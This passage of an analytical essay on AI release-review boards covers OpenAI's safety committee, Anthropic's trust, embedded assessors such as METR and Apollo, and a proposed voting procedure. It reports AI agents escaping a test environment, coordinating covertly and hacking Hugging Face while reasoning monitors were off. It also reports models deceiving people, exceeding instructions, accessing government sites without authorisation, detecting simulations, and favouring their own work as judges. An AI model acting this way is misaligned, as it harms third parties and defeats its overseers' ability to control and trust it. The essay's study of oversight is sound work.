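The best evidence that the safety committee uses its power comes from its chair, Kolter. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by Elon Musk, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had caused delays many other times by requesting more information before its final review. He reported no pushback from the company. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging.

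Kolter was under oath, so the committee has almost certainly delayed at least one release, but it is harder to tell how much the delays mattered. Kolter's standing depends partly on whether people think the committee works, and the public doesn't know which models it held up, for how long, or what changed before their release. A week's wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as a delay. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive.

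A committee that rarely intervenes may still have influence, because staff who expect it to object may fix a problem first or not propose the release at all. Neither response leaves a record of the committee's influence. To tell whether a committee is respected or just undemanding, outsiders would need to see the test results for models it approved without comment.

The committee may also lack the means to disagree. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in 2024, company leaders brief the committee on safety tests. Without their own staff, members would have trouble noticing what a briefing left out. The aducanumab panel would have had the same trouble if the FDA's statistician had not written a dissenting review.

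In the same trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". *Not For Private Gain* takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't see the foundation as an overseer. That may read too much into Taylor's words, which answered a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research.

### The Hugging Face incident

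On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from technical reports and news coverage. Agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) were supposed to be isolated, but they had been messaging each other on an improvised board since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

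About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They stole credentials, copied private code and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

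A committee that reviews releases could easily have missed this, because the harm came from models that OpenAI was still training and testing. Company staff seem to have made the important decisions, whether to stop an evaluation and when to restart it, as part of their routine work. OpenAI has not revealed whether anyone told the safety committee about the warnings in May and June. If nobody did, the committee needed better information, but if members knew and let the tests continue, they misjudged the risk and more information might not have helped.

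Not For Private Gain concludes that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable, but warnings are easier to interpret after a disaster, and engineers routinely patch servers and resume work. The report also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while," which is more troubling. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol had similarly grown used to damaged seals on the space shuttle. People who get used to small failures may not be protecting their earlier decisions or their shares, so removing conflicts of interest might not make them stop.

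The hack led OpenAI to slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited both the hack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security requirements. The safety committee was overseeing the investigation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate measures for research, use by its own staff and public release.

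Astra also exposed a gap in the release rules. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI expected to update it before building one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as Critical on September 1. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had promised to update the framework but had not yet done so. OpenAI was therefore working out the conditions for releasing a model that it had already built and planned to release soon. Stopping rules that a company sets for itself are already weak, and it must be even harder to write a strict one when the product it would stop is nearly ready.

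### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to a model it had already released. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests. It deceived people more than earlier models did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

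OpenAI decided against a release from which it had a great deal to gain, which counts against the claim that financial interests always win. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks no private company should have the final say on such models, but he still gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit. He rejects the suggestion that the decision was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

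OpenAI gave up less than it may seem, though. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had chosen not to release the model, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) called the decision a delay. OpenAI still had the earlier Astra on the market and planned to build later versions from the same base model, so it lost some months of sales but kept most of the value of what it had spent.

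OpenAI also had selfish reasons to be careful that month. It had paused training its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Another incident could have brought new regulation or driven customers away.

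Bayes' theorem shows why the timing weakens the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to put safety first or to mainly want to avoid a scandal. A company that puts safety first would hold back a model with such test results 90% of the time. One that mainly wants to avoid a scandal might do so 60% of the time in a month full of bad headlines. The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so holding the model back raises the chance that the company puts safety first from 50% to 60%. In a quiet month, when a company avoiding scandal might hold the model back only 10% of the time, the same decision would raise that chance to 90%. A similar refusal when nobody is watching would be much stronger evidence, but it might never make the news.

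The safety committee may have been involved in the decision, but neither Jackson nor the Associated Press mentions it, and the Associated Press attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. The decision therefore shouldn't be counted as a third use of the committee's power. The case does suggest that the company's own safety staff could win an argument with commercial consequences, which the engineers at Thiokol could not do the night before the *Challenger* launch.

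It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI applies its bar. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the earlier Astra, which OpenAI had released, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. It also noted that Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was considerably worse, or OpenAI had become stricter in the meantime. The company's disclosures are consistent with either explanation.

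### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five "financially disinterested" trustees who choose part of the company's board. The company presents this as an attempt to adapt corporate governance to the special challenges of AI. An ordinary board answers to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late. Trustees with no shares should find it easier to accept a delay.

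The trust can now appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The company's founders have controlled the election of the other three since its shares began trading in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the month before, describes a single special share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of those three directors, but no right to profits. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that such arrangements are common in technology and meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure.

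This protection helps if the founders are more cautious than their investors. It doesn't restrain founders who want to release a model they shouldn't, and they have financial reasons to want to. Apart from the special share, each founder reportedly owns a roughly equal stake in the business. The company also has bills to pay whether or not a model comes out on time. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

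The trust's four seats out of seven would outvote the founders' side, but only if the trust fills all four. In October 2026, before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported three directors appointed by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and one vacant seat. If those three had opposed the other three, the vote would have been tied, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have had the right to break the tie in favor of the founders' side. The company may have changed these rules when it listed its shares.

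Critics also doubt that the trust would keep its power in a serious dispute. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected some years ago that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. He concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule it if employees join them. Many employees own shares in the company, so their votes would not be a neutral check.

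The trustees' independence has limits too. Founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, but it does not describe the directors they appoint that way, and those directors vote on the company's business.

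None of this settles who decides on a release. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. The trust can receive advance notice of certain major board actions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. But notice doesn't let the trust block an action, and a release may never come before the board.

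Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. The chief executive and a designated responsible scaling officer then decided whether to go ahead, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust of their decision. The chief executive and the officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, so both had founders' stakes and had spent years building the company. Anthropic revises the policy often, so this process may have changed. If it hasn't, the trust can influence a release mainly by helping to replace a chief executive whose decisions it dislikes, usually after the model is out.

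### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published less about the people involved. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of 2025, staff test models against thresholds called critical capability levels. If a model reaches one, staff write an argument that it is safe enough to release, which an internal governance body must accept before the release. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff send their test results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance, who decide or delegate the decision.

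Neither document gives an outside body the power to halt a release or lists the decision-makers' shareholdings. Executives at both companies usually receive part of their pay in shares. Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from other businesses, so a single model probably affects their value less than it affects OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But Jackson argues that companies trailing in the race, including Google, have huge incentives to push past safety concerns and catch up.

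### Famous founders and careful companies

The proposer's reputation could influence these decisions independently of anyone's financial interests. A member of an internal board might trust a celebrated founder's judgement that a warning is nothing to worry about. OpenAI's directors also know what happened when the board dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Still, a director considering halting a release may remember that the board's formal power was not enough to keep Altman out.

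A company's reputation for caution might also lower scrutiny. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. If that reflects how it really works, it is useful evidence. But as with a laboratory's safety record, a reviewer could count it twice, once as evidence in itself and again by reading each ambiguous test result more favorably. Similarly, people outside OpenAI may trust a release more because Christiano sits on the committee, without knowing whether he supported it or what he saw.

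Reputation can also increase scrutiny. Jackson points to OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models as a reason not to trust its judgement. A company that has had several public incidents probably gets harder questions than one whose incidents nobody has noticed.

The experiments on famous names come from journals, conferences and standards bodies, so they can't show how large the effect is on an AI company's board. It would be hard to measure there because members always know whose model they are judging, there are few decisions, and companies don't publish what each member thought. Most of the reviewers who favoured Vernon Smith's paper had never met him, while members of an internal board work with the chief executive and have seen his mistakes. Familiarity might make them less impressed by his fame and more worried about their jobs.

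Outside reviewers would be easier to study. Researchers could take a real safety report on a model, remove identifying details, and randomly label copies with the names of different AI companies. If experts found the same evidence more convincing under one name than another, the difference would measure how much a company's reputation affects their judgment.

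## Which safeguards fit AI deployment review boards

A board inside an AI company can hide which colleagues want a release, though it cannot hide the proposer the way journals can. Members may judge a test report more favorably when it comes from a celebrated research lead than when the same report comes from a new hire, and they don't need the author's name to assess the results. The company could remove names and endorsements from the written evidence and have members score it before anyone argues for release.

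Hiding names would probably conceal fewer identities than redaction did at NIH, where reviewers still identified 22% of applicants. A company may have only one team that tests for biological risks, and everyone on the board will know who runs it. Board members also need to question the testers, so names can stay hidden only until members record their first scores. That may be long enough, since reviewers at the conference Shah studied rarely changed their scores after learning who the authors were.

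Board members should estimate a technology's risk before they hear the case for release, including anything about customers, revenue or a rival's launch date. People who read about a technology's benefits tend to judge it less risky.

AI boards also face repeat requests more often than most committees, because a company can resubmit a refused model within weeks. With the seven independent voters of the earlier example, an unsafe model has a 12.6% chance of getting a majority. If the company submits it five times and the board decides afresh each time, its chance of passing at least once is 49%. A real board would remember why it refused the model, which should lower that figure, but members may also tire of defending the refusal. The board can protect itself by hearing a model again only if the company states in writing what has changed.

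Recusal works badly here because employees usually own shares in the company, and many outside experts have worked for it or hope to. AI companies have therefore begun bringing in outside assessors, who advise on the evidence but have no vote.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are, has the widest access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in or depend on the company they assess.

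The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They do not see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) also reports.

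OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They will see some models' raw written reasoning and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce warns that this is not employee-like access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

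| | METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | METR staff at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic engaged METR | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person |
| Who pays | METR, which says it does not charge AI companies for evaluations | Under discussion; METR may use its own funds | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
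| What the company may redact | Anything | Information in agreed categories | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Who may publish | METR, unless Anthropic vetoed it | METR, with no veto | Transluce, but nothing about internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in the table. OpenAI was still training and testing the models that hacked Hugging Face, so an assessor who found the next such problem early might be unable to tell the public. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so it will have at least one account that the company did not write. Transluce can also take complaints straight to the committee.

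OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff could also keep critics out. OpenAI may screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but a conflict-of-interest rule removed a leading critic from the aducanumab panel. Transluce has promised to report which access requests OpenAI declines. A similar list of rejected staff, with reasons, would let outsiders see whether the screening removes critics.

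Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it, such as an engineer's worries, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, and a string of refusals would be a warning.

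Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Safety researchers say much the same in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a sign of independence, but an assessor has something to lose when the company it assesses might buy it.

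### What METR's reviews found

METR's October review is a useful test because Anthropic could veto it or redact any part of it, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

The review was fairly harsh. Anthropic had concluded that misalignment in its models (pursuing aims their makers did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 15, 2026. The reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they doubted that its methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Examples of worrying behaviour that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than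 outsiders would assume.

A release board's reason for judging a model safe matters more than the verdict itself. If a model is safe only because it can't do much damage, that reason doesn't apply to a stronger model. A board that recorded only "risk: low" could wrongly assume that the next model is safe too.

METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a claim in an earlier Anthropic report that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence about risk anyway. METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought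 the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR endorsed Anthropic's overall verdict in all three reviews but criticised the argument for it. The models may have been low-risk, in which case honest reviews would reach the same verdict. An assessor that wants to be invited back might also prefer to criticise the reasoning and not the conclusion. We can't tell from these reviews which explanation is right, but they do show that METR will publish criticism its host would rather not read.

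Redaction has limited what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the November review, was written by people who had been inside the company since August. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the agreed categories it described in October. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. A board inside the company need not accept these redactions and should insist on the unredacted version.

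METR's independence is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, depends on Anthropic's permission and is socially too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. That may be true, but few people could replace them. A board could accept the ties and still ask for a second assessor from outside that social circle.

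### Compared with the audit reforms in Gujarat

The Gujarat audit reform had four parts: random assignment, a fixed fee from a central fund, surprise repeat measurements and pay for accuracy. The AI agreements have at most half of the second part. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, so they can't lose one by being critical. But they still need access, which the company controls. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models for the November work.

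Unpaid work also depends on donors. Anthropic has said that a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay, but neither source of money exists yet. Meanwhile, 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly.

Who chooses the assessor may matter more than who pays. As an invented example, suppose three qualified assessors have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of objecting to a particular model. If the company knows them well enough to pick the mildest, the chance of an objection is 20%. Picking at random from the same three raises it to 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic chose assessors with a reputation for criticism, so neither seems to have looked for lenient ones so far, but the agreements don't prevent a company from doing so. Random assignment would need a larger pool of assessors who have already passed security checks at several companies. Anthropic,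 Google, Meta and OpenAI have at least shown that they will share an assessor, since all four gave METR access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Repeat measurements are harder for AI review boards to copy. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Two careful assessors may disagree about this, and a board could not pay them for accuracy because nobody could score their answers.

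A partial solution is to split that question into claims an assessor could show to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is built around four such claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A second team could search a random sample of the same logs without seeing the first team's answer. If it found an attempt the first team had missed, the board would have evidence about both the model's behavior and the first team's reliability.

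The board should see assessors' findings before the public does, whoever does the checking. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but if it also applied to the board, members might vote on a release without knowing about the hole.

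### Designs for boards and panels

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier set out the choices a company faces about the board: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision process and resources. The board could, for example, oversee releases, review risk management and hear from whistleblowers. They present options for each choice and don't prescribe one design.

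Two failures show why a board's legal form matters. Google cancelled an advisory council in 2019, about a week after announcing it, following protests over its membership. In 2022, nine members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones against their advice. Axon then paused the project, so the resignations had some effect, but members can resign only once. If a board's refusal binds the company, its members don't have to resign to stop a project. The design proposals rest on such cases and on analogy, and nobody has compared boards of different designs.

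*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, focuses on outside checks of a company's claims. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. The levels would help a board because "audited" can now mean anything from a six-week pilot to a permanent on-site team. Transluce's pilot is nearer the bottom of that scale. Even METR's access at Anthropic falls short of the top level, since Anthropic decides what can be redacted and withholds some information.

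The European Union has stricter rules on who may advise. Under the AI Act, members of a scientific panel advise the EU's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous general-purpose models. They must publish their interests and be independent of every provider of AI systems, so ties to a rival of the company under review would also disqualify an expert. This avoids the puzzling pattern in the FDA data, where members with ties to competitors were the ones more likely to vote yes. But it also excludes expertise, because much of the newest knowledge about these models is inside the companies. The Commission sought 60 experts, and in a group that large some members can make up for gaps in others' knowledge, whereas a board of seven could easily end up with nobody who has trained a large model.

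The United Nations chose a looser rule for its 40-member scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest. It bars UN employees and more than two people with the same affiliation, but people who work for AI companies can serve if they disclose those ties. The panel summarises research and approves nothing, so the looser rule is less risky there than it would be for a board that approves releases.

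### Language models as reviewers

A board with a thousand pages of test results may ask a language model to read them. Anthropic already does something similar. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which Anthropic, the proposer, had its own model assess its argument.

Language models seem to have some of human reviewers' bias toward prestige. Like *Prestige over Merit*, *Justice in Judgment* (Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) found that models favoured well-known institutions when they reviewed research papers listed under different affiliations.

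AI models used as evaluators can also favour their own work. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of answers with those of human experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the quality justified, and also favoured answers from other models by the same maker. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions with verifiable answers and found that much of the preference was justified, because the answers strong models preferred were often right. When strong models were wrong, however, they were especially likely to prefer their own answers. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced this problem.

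These experiments tested older models on short answers and research papers, so they don't show whether a current model would be lenient toward its maker's safety case. A board can find out by running the relabelling experiment suggested earlier for outside experts, which is easy to do with software. The model could score the same safety report a hundred times under each company's name. Each run starts with no memory of the last, so a consistent gap in scores would have to come from the name. Seven copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes, so the board shouldn't count them as seven independent opinions.

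### A procedure for a seven-member board

Suppose a company's review board has four employees and three outsiders, and the company can't release a model without the board's approval. The first decision is how many votes approval should require. The table assumes that 10% of the models the board reviews are unsafe and that each member judges independently and is right 70% of the time. It counts the harm of a false rejection as 1 and the harm of a false approval as 99.

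| Yes votes needed | Unsafe models approved | Safe models refused | Average harm per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.9% | 35.3% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.4% | 67.1% | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.02% | 91.8% | 0.83 |

Refusing every model would result in a loss of 0.90, so under these assumptions a simple majority is worse than releasing nothing. Requiring five votes is the best rule, and it also prevents the four employees from approving a model without persuading at least one outsider. However, under this rule the board would wrongly refuse about a third of safe models on the first attempt. A higher threshold also helps much less if members make the same mistake.

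The remaining steps follow the order of the decision. The delays are rough estimates, except for the six weeks and four months, which are the lengths of the Transluce and Apollo pilots.

| Step | Support | Delay | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone outside the product team sets the risk limit and the required tests before results arrive. | Laboratory | None, if done during training | None |
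| 2. Candidates for the outside seats learn that the board will publish their interests. Those with shares in the company or work from it must give them up or decline. | Laboratory and observational | None per release | Potentially large |
| 3. A central fund pays an assessor drawn at random from a qualified pool, and a second team repeats some of the tests. | Field trial, but in pollution audits and only as a package with accuracy pay | Six weeks to four months | Some, if the assessor is new to the company |
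| 4. Members privately score the risk from evidence without advocates' names or the case for release. | Laboratory; NIH's redaction result was inconclusive | A few days | Little, since names return at step 5 |
| 5. Members question the testers and the assessor, then hear the case for release. | Observational | One day | None |
| 6. All seven vote at once, and five yes votes approve. | Observational for simultaneous voting; argument for the threshold | Minutes, plus the cost of more refusals | None |
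| 7. Each member writes down reasons, and the full record goes to anyone who can overrule the board. | Argument | A few hours | None |
| 8. A refused model returns only with a written list of changes. Someone who did not vote for an approved model decides whether to withdraw it. | Argument for the first part; laboratory for the second | Weeks, for a refused model | Some, because the new person knows less |

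Suppose a model has a 1% risk limit. At step 4, the members put the risk at 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.8%, 2% and 3%. The chair sees five scores under the limit but doesn't announce them. At step 5, the member who scored 3% asks whether anyone tested a safeguard against users who split a dangerous request into many harmless ones. The assessor says no, and a colleague who had scored 0.8% changes her mind. The vote is four to three in favour, which would be enough under majority voting but not under this board's rule, so the board refuses the model. It names the missing test in its written reasons, so the company knows what to bring back.

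Step 3 has the strongest evidence and causes by far the longest delay. A company can avoid most of that delay by letting the assessor start while the model is still being trained, as METR's staff can at Anthropic. A company in a hurry will be tempted to skip this step and keep only the written reasons and the simultaneous vote, which add almost no delay, but its board would then be voting on evidence that only the proposer had checked.
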